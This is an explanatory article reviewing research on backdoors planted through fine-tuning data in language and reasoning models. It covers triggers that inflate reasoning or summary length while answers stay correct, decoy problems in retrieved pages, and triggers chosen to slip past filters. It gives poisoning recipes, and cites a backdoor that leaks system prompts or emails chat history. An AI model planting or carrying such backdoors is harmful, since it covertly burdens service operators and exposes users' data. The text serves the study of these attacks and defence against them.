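# Hidden triggers in fine-tuned reasoning models that change how the model reasons while its answers stay correct

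## What a hidden trigger in a reasoning model is

Whoever supplies a language model's training examples can plant a behaviour that later users don't know about, which security researchers call a backdoor. The backdoor stays inactive until the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which is usually a word or phrase. Most backdoors in the literature change the model's answers. A newer kind changes how the model reasons before it answers, or how long its reply is, and the attacker wants the answer to stay correct so that nobody investigates.

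*BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The model is asked how many hours Kalinda and her mother need to finish a 360-piece jigsaw puzzle if Kalinda places 4 pieces a minute and her mother places half as many. Together they place 6 a minute, so they need 60 minutes, and the answer is 1. The model gave that answer without a trigger, with the trigger added once at the end of the question, and with it added twice, but its output grew from 117 tokens (words or parts of words) to 289 and then 368. The paper's standard trigger was the word "TODO", which programmers use to mark unfinished work. The model used the extra tokens to recheck its answer. With one trigger it looked at the combined rate again, and with two it double-checked its work and then tried an alternative approach.

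The model was DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with about seven billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Some services show it to the user and others hide it, which affects who can notice a change in the reasoning.

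Yi and colleagues fine-tuned this existing model, meaning that they trained it further on a small set of examples. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which each example pairs a prompt with a target response, and training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each successive token of the target. Some of the examples were unmodified problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Others were poisoned examples, in which the prompt ended with the trigger and the response contained a padded trace followed by the right answer. Training treats both kinds of example alike, and the model learns to produce a long trace when the trigger is present and an ordinary one otherwise.

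Fine-tuning of this kind takes few computing resources, largely because of a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, so the tuned model uses W + (α/r)BA. Here B and A are thin matrices, r (the rank) is their narrow dimension, and α is a scaling factor. At rank 8, which Yi and colleagues used, the correction to a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 64,000 numbers to learn, compared with 16 million in the full matrix. Anyone with the weights can then add the correction to W and release the result as an ordinary model file.

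*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors that act on reasoning, traces backdoors to computer vision in 2017. An attacker might add a small pattern to some training pictures of dogs and label them as cats, and the trained classifier would then label any picture with that pattern as a cat. Anyone who happens on the trigger might notice the wrong output, whereas in the jigsaw case the only evidence is a token count.

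### Who plants the trigger, who sends it and who pays

The research describes two kinds of attacker: model publishers and data contributors. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) had already made this distinction in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, and most of what follows about cost depends on it.

Yi and colleagues assume that the attacker fine-tunes a model, with full control over its training, and uploads it to a public model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face. A developer downloads the model and builds a service on it. The attacker has no access to the developer's machines, but uses the service like any other customer and sends it questions with the trigger attached. These questions make the developer's hardware do extra computation, and if enough of them arrive, other customers wait longer.

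This hurts the developer only if the attacker is not billed by the token, because per-token billing would pass the cost of each triggered question back to the attacker. But as Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *OverThink*, consumer chatbots and coding assistants usually offer free tiers or flat subscriptions, while the company behind the application pays for every token its model produces, including reasoning tokens that the user never sees.

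*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a second attacker with much less control, who can alter only a fraction of the data that someone else will use for fine-tuning. This attacker cannot change the model's architecture, the training procedure or the system that later runs the model. The attacker could be a contributor to a public dataset or an insider at a company that fine-tunes models for clients. In one of the paper's scenarios, a rival vendor supplies the poisoned data. The victim unintentionally creates the backdoor by training on the altered data.

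This attacker has no particular reason to become a customer, so other people must send the trigger. Liu and colleagues list three ways it can arrive: in a user's own question, in a passage that the application retrieves and adds to the prompt, or in a template that software inserts automatically. Their triggers are stilted instructions, such as a request to "painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations", and they chose rare wording so that users would seldom type it by chance. A template is therefore more dependable than a user's own question. If a workplace plug-in contained the phrase, it would activate the backdoor every time an employee used it, and nobody in the office would know that the wording had any effect.

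Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, looked instead for a trigger that honest users would type. They fine-tuned models to summarise documents and poisoned 2% of the training examples that asked for a brief summary. In one version, the poisoned examples used the word "Briefly" where the clean ones used "Tersely", and each had a long summary as its target. A user who later asks for a summary with the word "Briefly" gets a long one. These models write no reasoning trace, so the backdoor lengthens the reply itself, but a longer reasoning trace raises costs in the same way. Li and colleagues note that output tokens typically cost five times as much as input tokens, and with usage-based pricing the user pays for them.

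In either setting, someone also has to supply the electricity and machine time. Liu and colleagues estimated the time and energy needed for one request to a 32-billion-parameter model running on four A100 processors. A normal response of about 300 tokens took 5 to 10 seconds and roughly 0.005 kilowatt-hours. A triggered response of about 10,000 tokens took 3 to 5 minutes and 0.13 kilowatt-hours, about 26 times as much energy. The energy figures are approximate because they are based on running time and average power draw.

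Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FragToken* that ordinary traffic dilutes triggered attacks, so a large effect on one request can still be a small effect on a service. If a share f of requests carries the trigger and each of those costs ρ times the usual amount, total cost rises by a factor of 1 + f(ρ − 1). At f = 1%, the jigsaw example with two triggers (ρ of about 3.1) adds 2% to the bill, which would be lost in normal variation. The 33-fold token increase in Liu and colleagues' example adds 32%. An attacker who sends the trigger personally therefore needs either many requests or a very strong effect, whereas customers supply the volume for a trigger like "Briefly" by using the word in their own requests.

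### Two older ways to waste computation

*OverThink*, which Kumar and colleagues first released in February 2025, describes an attack that works through text the model reads and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Suppose a chatbot answers a question by fetching a web page. The attacker has planted a decoy on that page, an unrelated problem that takes a lot of reasoning, along with instructions to solve it and not mention it in the answer. The model works through the decoy in its reasoning trace and then answers the user's question correctly.

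Kumar and colleagues chose the decoys by experiment, because a problem's difficulty for people was a poor guide to how much reasoning it would trigger. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles, but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers then had a language model refine the decoys over several rounds and inserted them into web pages, documents and code repositories. A later revision of the paper, which covers newer models, reports increases of 13, 46 and 12 times on three sets of questions.

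The attacker's aim is almost the same as that of Yi and colleagues, a long reasoning trace and a correct answer. But here the cause is in the page the model reads. The effect stops when the page is removed, a different model reading the same page may well be affected too, and a developer who checks what the application fetched will find a decoy Sudoku there. Liu and colleagues argue that a backdoor is more dependable, and they tested both on one 14-billion-parameter model. Their trigger pushed the trace past twice the normal median length in 94% of runs, while the decoy did so in 20%. The test favoured the backdoor, because they attached a decoy to mathematics problems, whereas Kumar and colleagues designed theirs to hide in retrieved text.

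Denial-of-service poisoning does change the weights, and Gao and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it. They had observed that a model seldom writes more than the longest response in its fine-tuning data, whatever the prompt asks for. They therefore fine-tuned GPT-4o on nine normal examples and one in which a request to repeat something led to a response of the maximum length. This took less than a dollar on OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. When later asked to repeat a phrase some number of times, the model kept writing until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens, while a model tuned on clean examples stopped at about 490. The poisoned model's scores on ordinary prompts did not change.

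That version needs an open instruction to repeat. Gao and colleagues also added a hidden trigger for attackers who publish models. A language model stops when it produces an end-of-text marker, so they removed this marker from the poisoned responses, and the model learned not to stop when the trigger appeared. In one variant, the responses also followed patterns that invite continuation, such as counting. Anyone who sees the output can immediately tell that the model is malfunctioning.

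In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generalize this difference into two categories. In overthinking, the surplus text stays on the task and the model stops normally. In unbounded drift, the model strays from the task or loses the ability to stop, and typically falls into loops. They classify *BadReasoner*, *BadThink* and Kumar and colleagues' decoys as overthinking. Length alone does not distinguish the two categories, since a 10,000-token trace can stay on task and a loop can be cut off at 2,000 tokens.

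### The defining condition

Call the backdoored model M′ and the clean control model M, meaning the same base model fine-tuned in the same way on unpoisoned data. Write x for a prompt, x ⊕ t for the same prompt with the trigger added, r for the reasoning trace, |r| for its length in tokens and a for the answer. A length trigger of the kind that Yi and colleagues describe then meets three requirements:

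1. With the trigger, the trace is much longer: |r′(x ⊕ t)| ≫ |r′(x)|.
2. With the trigger, accuracy is about what the clean model achieves: Acc(a′(x ⊕ t)) ≈ Acc(a(x)).
3. Without the trigger, M′ behaves like M, in the length of its traces as well as in its answers.

For a trigger that shortens the trace or alters its style, the first requirement is instead that the trace be markedly shorter or markedly different in style. The other two requirements stay the same. Yi and colleagues also want the trigger to look like a harmless part of the prompt.

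The sign ≫ does not specify a threshold. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful on a prompt when the triggered trace is more than twice as long as the clean one, and the jigsaw example meets this threshold with a single trigger. The natural measure of the effect's size is the length ratio, which is the mean length with the trigger divided by the mean length without it, in the same model. Not all published figures are calculated this way. Liu and colleagues average the ratios for individual prompts, which gives prompts with short clean traces a great deal of weight. If the traces for two prompts grow from 100 to 2,000 tokens and from 2,000 to 4,000, the ratio of the means is 2.9, while the mean of the ratios is 11.

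The second requirement also has a weaker and a stronger version. Yi and colleagues compare average accuracy, so a triggered model could get different questions wrong and still pass. Liu and colleagues ask for the same answer to the same question, but they include this in a single quantity for the attacker to maximise, which is the average length ratio over prompts, counted as zero wherever the answer changes. Longer traces can therefore make up for changed answers. A model that multiplies its traces by 60 and keeps half its answers scores 30, while one that multiplies them by 10 and keeps every answer scores 10. The attacker hopes the answers will stay correct, but whether a given backdoor achieves this has to be measured, and in some of Liu and colleagues' own runs it did not.

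The clean control model is needed because a prompt's wording can affect any reasoning model, even one that hasn't been poisoned. For example, a model may think longer when a prompt tells it to check its work. Li and colleagues therefore also tested their neutral trigger phrases on clean models, and found that reasoning length changed by less than 7%.

The third requirement excludes Wang and colleagues' own attack. Most text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and a model normally chooses a split that uses few tokens. They fine-tuned four models to write in smaller pieces, so that replies of ordinary visible length took, on average, between 1.99 and 2.46 times as many tokens, depending on the model. This happens on every prompt, without a trigger. A buyer who has the original model can detect the change by running a few questions through both models and comparing token counts. With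 a triggered backdoor, the counts would look normal unless one of the questions contained the trigger.

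## What can serve as a trigger

A trigger can be anything the model can detect in its input, including a word, a manner of phrasing or even the number of tokens. The choice of trigger affects whether a test question happens to contain it. An attacker also has to consider whether a filter on incoming prompts would flag the trigger and how often honest users would set it off by accident. An attacker who sends the trigger personally wants accidental activations to be very rare, because they could expose the backdoor. But if the attacker poisons another company's data and relies on its customers to activate the backdoor, the trigger should come up often in ordinary use.

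In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested ONION, a filter that looks for odd text, against their own trigger. ONION deletes each word in turn and measures the change in perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model. If the perplexity drops by more than a set amount, ONION treats the word as suspicious and removes it from the prompt. Yi, Liu and Li and their colleagues didn't test their triggers against a filter of this kind, so one can only infer from how the filter works whether it would catch them.

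### Rare words and stilted instructions

Yi and colleagues set the strength of their trigger by repeating "TODO". In one experiment, they trained models on one, two and three copies and then tested them with four, which made the traces even longer. The models had apparently learned a general relation between the number of copies and trace length, so an attacker can choose a strength that never appeared in the poisoned data.

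A filter should find "TODO" at the end of a question about jigsaw puzzles fairly easily, since the question reads better without it. Repeating the word may help the attacker a little, because ONION deletes one word at a time. Deleting one of two copies leaves the text still odd, so the perplexity drops by less. Few people would type "TODO" after a school arithmetic problem, but programmers often write it in code comments, so a coding assistant built on such a model would receive it every day. However, Yi and colleagues placed it before or after a question and did not test it in the middle of pasted code.

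The trigger can also be a common phrase. Yi and colleagues used the sentence "what do you think?" and found that, in the seven-billion-parameter model, more copies again produced more tokens. A single copy at the end of a question is ordinary English, so a filter would have little to detect, and many honest users would activate the trigger by accident.

Liu and colleagues reworded common requests into stilted instructions, which fall somewhere in between. "Double-check your reasoning thoroughly" became "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations", and a request to explain every step became "Kindly elucidate each step meticulously". The word "ratiocinations" is improbable in any prompt, but the sentence is grammatical and suits a mathematics question. Deleting the word leaves a broken sentence that may be no more probable than the original. Another of their triggers, "Present the full derivation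 of your thought process", contains no rare word. A filter would probably let it through, and a student might well type it.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that using a rare phrase has a drawback, since the phrase must appear often enough during training for the model to learn it. A service that paraphrases or cleans up prompts before passing them to the model may also remove the trigger, even if no one has noticed it.

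These phrases also make a backdoor's effect harder to measure, because they all ask for careful work and a clean model might comply. None of Liu and colleagues' four measures involves running the phrase through a clean model. The increases they report are probably too large for the wording to explain, but a weaker backdoor of this type would be hard to distinguish from a model that was just following the instruction.

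### A neutral phrase

Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing words unrelated to length. They used "seriously" and "Tell me seriously" as triggers and placed them directly before the instruction, as in "seriously Tersely summarize the above text."

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma3-1B and Gemma3-12B). One set of training documents came from Multi-LexSum, a collection of American civil-rights lawsuits with expert summaries at three lengths. The case files are too long to use as input, so they used the longest summary as the document, the one-paragraph summary as the long target and the one-sentence summary as the short target. The other set came from CNN/DailyMail, which pairs news articles with their highlights. They used the highlights as the short target and had a language model expand them into the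 long target.

Each document produced two training examples, one pairing a request beginning "Tersely" with the short summary and one pairing a request beginning "Verbosely" with the long summary. In 2% of the terse examples, the attacker added the trigger to the request and replaced the short summary with the long one. The attacker left the verbose examples alone, so 1% of all examples were poisoned, or about 23 given the 1,129 legal cases in the training split.

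The table gives the length ratios for replies to terse requests. Each is a mean over ten training runs, with 200 unseen documents per run.

| Model | Legal, "seriously" | Legal, "Tell me seriously" | News, "seriously" | News, "Tell me seriously" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma3-1B | 6.2 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 6.4 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

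The trigger phrase made the poisoned models' legal summaries grow by a factor of 6.2 to 7.3 and their news summaries by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3, while it changed the length of the clean control models' summaries by less than 7%. Model size made little difference. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' terse summaries were 95% to 112% as long as the clean models'.

All of these figures, including the change of under 7% in the clean models, count the tokens in summarisers' replies. Li and colleagues did not measure reasoning traces in any model. A neutral phrase may well work on traces too, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

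The difference between legal and news documents comes from the training data. Fine-tuning teaches each model to write summaries at two lengths, and the poisoned examples attach a new cue to the long summaries, which the model is already learning to write on request. The trigger therefore moves the model from its short length to its long one, so summary length should grow by roughly the ratio of the two. In the legal data, the short summaries average 30 tokens and the long ones 157, a ratio of about 5.2. In the news data, the averages are 65 and 200, a ratio of about 3.1.

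The match is loose, since the legal results are above 5.2 and the news results below 3.1. When Li and colleagues gave the clean models instructions that openly asked for length, with "Expanded" or "exhaustive" in place of "Tersely", the summaries of legal documents grew by a factor of 5.5 to 8.3. The backdoored models were therefore writing about as much on these documents as a clean model does when asked for a long summary. Such words are useless to an attacker as triggers because they lengthen the summaries without any poisoning.

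On news articles, the trigger made summaries 1.6 to 2.3 times as long on average, which is less than the full switch from the short to the long average length. It may have worked fully on roughly 30% to 60% of the articles and not at all on the rest, or it may have lengthened every summary part of the way. The published means fit both explanations. Li and colleagues also capped news summaries at 256 tokens, which may have cut off the longest ones.

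Making the summary of a legal document seven times longer raises the user's bill by about 70%, because the user also pays for the document. The legal inputs average 1,108 tokens, which cost as much as 222 output tokens at a fifth of the output price. If the summary grows from 30 tokens to 210, the total rises from the price of 252 output tokens to the price of 432. For a reasoning model that answers a short question with a long trace, the increase in the bill would be closer to the increase in length, since output makes up most of the cost.

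Li and colleagues then measured the quality of the longer summaries. They used ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap with a reference summary from 0 to 1, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate each summary from 1 to 5 for relevance and for consistency with the source. The consistency rating should fall if a model pads its summary with invented facts. On legal documents, the smallest model scored 0.465 on ROUGE-L when triggered by "seriously" and 0.447 when openly asked for a long summary. Relevance was 3.88 with the trigger and 3.91 with the open request, and consistency was 4.36 and 4.34. The trigger "Tell me seriously" did slightly worse, with a ROUGE-L of 0.412 and a relevance of 3.76.

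The news summaries matched their long references less well. The smallest model scored 0.469 with "seriously" and 0.549 with an open request, as one would expect from summaries that were shorter than full length. They were still faithful to the article. Across all four models, both datasets and both phrases, the judge rated the triggered summaries above the same model's terse ones for relevance and consistency, although the gain in consistency was sometimes only 0.01.

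This is decent evidence that the extra text was real summary rather than filler. However, the judge was a small model that gave almost everything a relevance score between 3.6 and 4.2, so it might have missed a few minor errors. Faithfulness is also an easier standard to meet than correctness. The user asked for one sentence and received an accurate paragraph, so they can see that the model didn't follow the instruction.

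"Seriously Tersely summarize" is clumsy English, and the filter ONION would have a good chance of removing the first word. "Tell me seriously" is more natural but still fits badly with what follows. People sometimes write "seriously" to a chatbot, but rarely just before asking for a summary, so they would rarely set off the trigger by accident.

### An ordinary synonym

The trigger can be an ordinary word such as "Briefly". The poisoned request is then "Briefly summarize the above text.", which contains no added phrase to remove and nothing that a filter for odd text would flag. On legal documents, replies to "Briefly" were 6.8 times as long as replies to "Tersely" in Qwen3-0.6B and 7.1 times as long in Qwen3-8B. The judge gave the "Briefly" replies about the same consistency scores as replies to an explicit request for a long summary.

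Li and colleagues then tried other adverbs in the same sentence. The poisoned models also wrote long replies for words such as "succinctly", "compactly" and "shortly", which the attacker had not used as triggers. These replies were nearly as long as those for "Verbosely", probably because a language model represents words of similar meaning in similar ways, so training that ties "Briefly" to long summaries also affects words with similar meanings. "Tersely" is an exception because the remaining 98% of the terse examples still pair it with short summaries.

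However, the clean models also wrote noticeably more for these synonyms than for "Tersely", though less than the poisoned ones did. Their fine-tuning had trained them to write a single sentence of about 30 tokens for "Tersely", but it had not covered "succinctly", and a succinct summary of a lawsuit can easily be longer than a sentence in ordinary usage. The figure of under 7% applies only to the neutral phrase.

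This makes the clean control essential for the synonym result. As an invented example, suppose that "succinctly" makes replies six times as long as "Tersely" does in a poisoned model, and three times as long in a clean one. The poisoning then accounts for only a doubling, but someone who tested only the poisoned model would attribute the full sixfold difference to it. The ratios of 6.8 and 7.1 for "Briefly" need the same caution, because a clean model would have produced part of them anyway.

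This design is meant to be triggered by accident. If three requests in ten used "Briefly" or a related word, and each cost 70% more, the service's bill would rise by about 21%, minus whatever the clean model would have added. A customer who asks for a brief summary and gets a paragraph may be annoyed, but few would suspect tampering, because chatbots are often wordier than people would like.

### The length of the input

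Wen and colleagues found that the length of a prompt can serve as a trigger, regardless of its particular words. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer architecture, which processes a prompt's tokens in parallel and needs separate information about each token's position. Without it, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input. This information also reflects the prompt's length, so a model can learn to behave differently at a certain length.

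To use input length as a trigger, the attacker pairs ordinary texts of the chosen length with the unwanted output in the training data. Wen and colleagues tested three conditions: a minimum number of tokens, a range, and an exact number. In news classification, each condition produced the attacker's label on more than 96% of the inputs that met it, in four models of about four to seven billion parameters.

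Researchers tested a model whose backdoor was meant to start at 90 tokens. To find out what the model was responding to, they took texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect. Doubling the spacing between positions made the model give the attacker's label 82% of the time, and tripling it raised this to 100%, compared with a normal rate of 24%. The model was using the distances between tokens, which grow with the length of a text.

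A length trigger takes effect gradually, because the model can't easily tell neighbouring positions apart. Wen and colleagues trained another model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, once the input reached 64 tokens. It did so in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, 55% at 63, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. Some inputs below the threshold therefore also set off the backdoor.

ONION, a defense that deletes out-of-place words, had no trigger word to remove because the trigger was the input's length. On inputs of 100 tokens, its most aggressive setting deleted about ten tokens from each, and the attack still worked 90.5% of the time. The success rate fell slightly because the deletions made some inputs shorter than the threshold.

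Honest users can accidentally set off a minimum-length trigger in a long conversation. In another experiment, the poisoned model had learned to call an email tool and send the chat history to the attacker. It made this call in 1% of simulated conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 78% of those above 700, although the last group contained only 32 trials. An attacker can reduce accidental activation by also requiring a specific word. Wen and colleagues required both a minimum length and the string "cf" at the start. Their model tended to respond to "cf" alone until they added more training examples in which "cf" appeared in inputs just below the minimum length and had no effect.

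Wen and colleagues tested whether the method could produce wrong labels, leaked prompts and tool calls, but not whether it could change how long a model reasons. If it can, it would raise the cost of long conversations, which operators already expect to be expensive. Checking for such a backdoor would require comparing the model with a clean one on prompts of the same length, since a long prompt may lead to a longer reasoning trace even without a backdoor.

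## How poisoned examples teach a model to reason longer

To implant a length trigger, the attacker must train the model on padded reasoning traces when the trigger is present and ordinary traces when it is absent. Of the two main designs for text-only reasoning models, Yi and colleagues (July 2025) add redundant checks after a correct solution, while Liu and colleagues (November 2025) put a long passage with no logical content before it. Both use supervised fine-tuning, but the published increases in reasoning length differ by a factor of ten or more.

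### Redundant checks after the solution

Yi and colleagues start with a problem q that has a correct trace and a correct answer. They choose a strength S, which is a whole number, and append the trigger t to the problem S times:

q* = q ⊕ t ⊕ t ⊕ … ⊕ t (S copies of t)

Another language model, the teacher, then extends the correct trace with exactly S redundant checks, like those in the jigsaw example, and keeps the answer the same.

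The attacker mixes these poisoned examples with unaltered ones and fine-tunes on both together. In the paper's notation, the new weights are

θ* = arg min L(θ; D_clean ∪ D_poison)

where L is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the target text. Nothing in L refers to a trigger or to length.

The model learns to link triggers to longer reasoning because clean and poisoned examples continue differently after the trace reaches the solution. A clean trace ends there, while a trace from an example with one trigger begins a check. The model can't give both continuations a high probability at once, so it lowers its loss by using the prompt to tell the cases apart, and the number of triggers is the only feature that always distinguishes them. Yi and colleagues call this an implicit contrast. If every training example had a trigger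 and a padded trace, the model could do just as well by padding every trace.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned five reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 in versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Marco-o1 with 7 billion, and QwQ with 32 billion. The training set had 300 examples: 100 clean, 100 poisoned with one trigger and 100 poisoned with two. They trained clean control models on the original versions of the same 300 problems. They tested each model on 100 questions each from GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder competition problems) and CoT-Flan (commonsense and logic).

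The table gives the average output length in tokens, as a range across the five models. The counts include the final answer, which is usually short.

| Questions | Clean control, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, one trigger | Backdoored, two triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-Flan | 49–51 | 62–87 | 195–217 | 272–281 |
| GSM8K | 130–150 | 135–171 | 313–330 | 417–458 |
| MATH-500 | 233–272 | 236–269 | 680–778 | 859–898 |

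Yi and colleagues summarise the effect as outputs 2 to 4 times as long as the clean model's with one trigger, and 3 to 5 times as long with two. The CoT-Flan results slightly exceed that range, reaching 5.8 times in QwQ. The length ratio defined earlier, which divides by the same model's output length without a trigger, ranges from 1.9 to 3.5 with one trigger and from 2.5 to 4.5 with two.

Those ratios are lower mainly because the backdoor leaks on CoT-Flan. Even without a trigger, the backdoored models wrote 22% to 74% more there than the clean controls. That's only 11 to 37 extra tokens per question, too few to notice on a bill. But it means the models don't fully meet the requirement to behave normally without the trigger, and someone with a clean control model could measure the difference.

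Yi and colleagues also gave the clean control models the triggered prompts. Adding one or two copies of "TODO" raised or lowered their average output length by at most 16%, so the word itself explains very little of the effect.

They overstate the increase by describing it as proportional to the trigger's strength. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the first trigger added more text than the second. On MATH-500, the first added 437 to 542 tokens and the second only 120 to 191. More triggers still gave longer traces, and this held in all five models when they were tested with a fourth copy, which training had not included. The training set for that test had 400 examples, with 100 clean ones and 100 at each strength from one to three.

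### A long passage before the solution

Liu and colleagues write the training data as triples (x, r, y) of a question, a correct trace and a correct answer. The attacker leaves most of these alone and alters the rest, so the poisoned dataset is

D′ = {(x, r, y) for the clean examples} ∪ {(x ⊕ trigger, r′, y) for the poisoned ones}

The poisoning rate α is the share of examples in D′ that are poisoned. The padded trace is r′ = R ⊕ r, where R is a long passage placed before the original trace r. The model therefore learns to write R before solving the problem.

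R has to look at home in a mathematical trace without contributing a single step to any solution. In the excerpt that Liu and colleagues publish, the passage stresses the need to understand the structure of the problem, imagines some general function, and considers whether to assume that it is continuous. No actual problem appears. They found such passages by having a language model write candidates and then score them:

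Score(R) = λ₁ · (average similarity of R to the clean traces) + λ₂ · (fluency of R)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ add up to 1. Similarity covers both subject matter and style. The search keeps the best candidates from each round, uses them to prompt for better ones, and accepts only passages longer than a minimum length C. The score contains no term for the answer because Liu and colleagues rely on the correct trace that follows R to keep the answer right.

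The formula uses the same passage, R, for the whole dataset. The main experiments poisoned 150 of 500 training examples and went through them three times, so a model would have been trained on R 450 times. Much of what the backdoored model writes may therefore be memorized from R.

Liu and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. With a passage length C of 20,000, the triggered traces were 7 to 12 times as long as the clean ones on MATH-500 and 30 to 40 times as long on GSM8K. With C at 40,000, they were 11 to 18 times as long on MATH-500 and 51 to 64 times as long on GSM8K. In 23 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and passage length, every triggered trace was more than twice as long as the clean one. In the remaining combination, 95% were.

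These figures are less precise than they look. Each setting used 15 test questions, and Liu and colleagues removed outliers and degenerate traces after the runs. Even without that screening, a perfect score on 15 questions would be compatible with a true success rate of about 82%. An increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the results don't establish a success rate of 100%.

The denominator also matters. Liu and colleagues define the attacker's objective by dividing by the backdoored model's trace length without the trigger, but the ratio they report divides by the clean model's trace length. The two ratios agree only if the backdoored model writes traces of normal length when the trigger is absent. They don't check this with any of their four measures, since the one for untriggered prompts covers only accuracy. Yi and colleagues' leak on CoT-Flan shows why trace length without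 the trigger is worth checking.

Liu and colleagues also give C in inconsistent units, using words in the main text, characters in one appendix and tokens in another. Only characters make sense, because they cut off every training example at 16,384 tokens, and neither 20,000 words nor 20,000 tokens would fit. At about four characters per token, the two passages are roughly 5,000 and 10,000 tokens long, which agrees with their estimate of about 10,000 tokens for a triggered response.

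A simple calculation explains most of the results. If the model writes a passage of P tokens and then its usual trace of L tokens, the ratio of total length to usual length is (P + L)/L, or 1 + P/L. Yi and colleagues' clean models wrote up to 150 tokens on GSM8K, so 150 is a reasonable guess for L. The table also includes Liu and colleagues' tests of shorter passages on GSM8K.

| C in characters | P in tokens, roughly | 1 + P/150 | Reported ratio on GSM8K |
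|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 6,000 | 1,500 | 11 | 14 |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 34 | 30–40 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 68 | 51–64 |

The fit is good for such a crude estimate. It may also explain why the ratios are so much higher on GSM8K than on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues think that GSM8K's shorter and looser questions lead to more open-ended reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the model writes the same passage in both cases, which adds proportionally more to a short trace than to a long one.

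The results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a much harder contest, are consistent with this. The ratios were only 4.8 for the 2024 problems and 5.0 for the 2025 problems. The number of extra tokens, which somebody pays for, may have been about the same throughout.

Liu and colleagues compared the backdoor with Kumar and colleagues' decoy problems, and the result also fits this account. The backdoor worked in 94% of runs and the decoys in 20%. Nearly all the decoy traces stayed below 3,000 tokens, while the backdoored ones often ran well past 10,000. A decoy lengthens the trace only if the model works on it, whereas the backdoored model has learned a long text that it writes whatever the question is.

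### Repeating the solution

As a baseline, Liu and colleagues also tried plain repetition. They copied the correct trace several times and joined the copies with a bridging phrase e, such as "Let's re-evaluate":

r′ = r ⊕ e ⊕ r ⊕ e ⊕ … ⊕ e ⊕ r

They tested this on one model with seven billion parameters.

| Repetitions in the training traces | Reported ratio, MATH-500 | Reported ratio, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
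| 3 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 37 | 141 |
| 12 | 46 | 204 |

Going from six copies to nine multiplies the length ratio by 13 on MATH-500 and 17 on GSM8K, though nine copies would be expected to make a trace only about nine times as long. The model probably learned to repeat itself without learning when to stop, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues call unbounded drift than to overthinking.

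Liu and colleagues conclude that repetition gives an attacker poor control over length. The looped traces were also easier for a classifier trained on writing style to recognise. The redundant checks in Yi and colleagues' design are a kind of repetition too, but in most experiments their training data contained only one or two checks, and each was new text that led to an end.

### Why one effect is so much larger

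The size of the effect depends mostly on how much padding the attacker puts into the training data. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that the longer they made the one repetitive example in GPT-4o's fine-tuning data, the longer the model went on when asked to repeat a phrase. Its responses to other kinds of request, such as counting or writing a long article, stayed the same length.

Yi and colleagues' two checks add about 200 to 660 tokens to a response, depending on the question, while Liu and colleagues' main passages add perhaps 5,000 or 10,000. When the padding is similar in length, the traces grow by similar factors. Liu and colleagues' shortest passage, at roughly 500 tokens, made GSM8K traces 3.8 times as long as the clean model's, and two triggers in Yi and colleagues' models made them 2.9 to 3.5 times as long.

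The designs differ in whether the padding grows with the length of the solution. Checking a long solution takes more text than checking a short one, so with two triggers, Yi and colleagues' models added around 200 tokens on CoT-Flan, 260 to 320 on GSM8K and 600 to 660 on MATH-500. The ratio therefore stayed in a fairly narrow range. Liu and colleagues' passage has much the same length for every question, so its ratio falls as the questions get harder.

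Both groups measured their ratios against very short traces. Most of the original traces in Yi and colleagues' datasets have fewer than 500 tokens, and fine-tuning on them made even the clean control models brief, at 130 to 150 tokens for a GSM8K problem. With two triggers, the highest average in any model was 898 tokens. Yi and colleagues say that reasoning models normally write thousands of tokens, so their triggered models reason less than an ordinary reasoning model, and a developer who knew the original DeepSeek-R1 might find the backdoored version oddly terse. Liu and colleagues' clean responses were also short, at about 300 tokens in their cost estimate.

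Suppose a model normally writes 5,000 tokens on a problem. Reciting a 10,000-token passage first would make the ratio 3, and a 5,000-token passage would make it 2. The effect of redundant checks is much less certain. If two checks still added 650 tokens, the trace would grow by 13%, which is hard to tell from normal variation. If the checks grew with the trace and the ratio stayed near 3, they would add 10,000 tokens. The contest problems that Liu and colleagues tried come closest to this case, and Yi and colleagues ran no comparable test.

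### How many poisoned examples it takes

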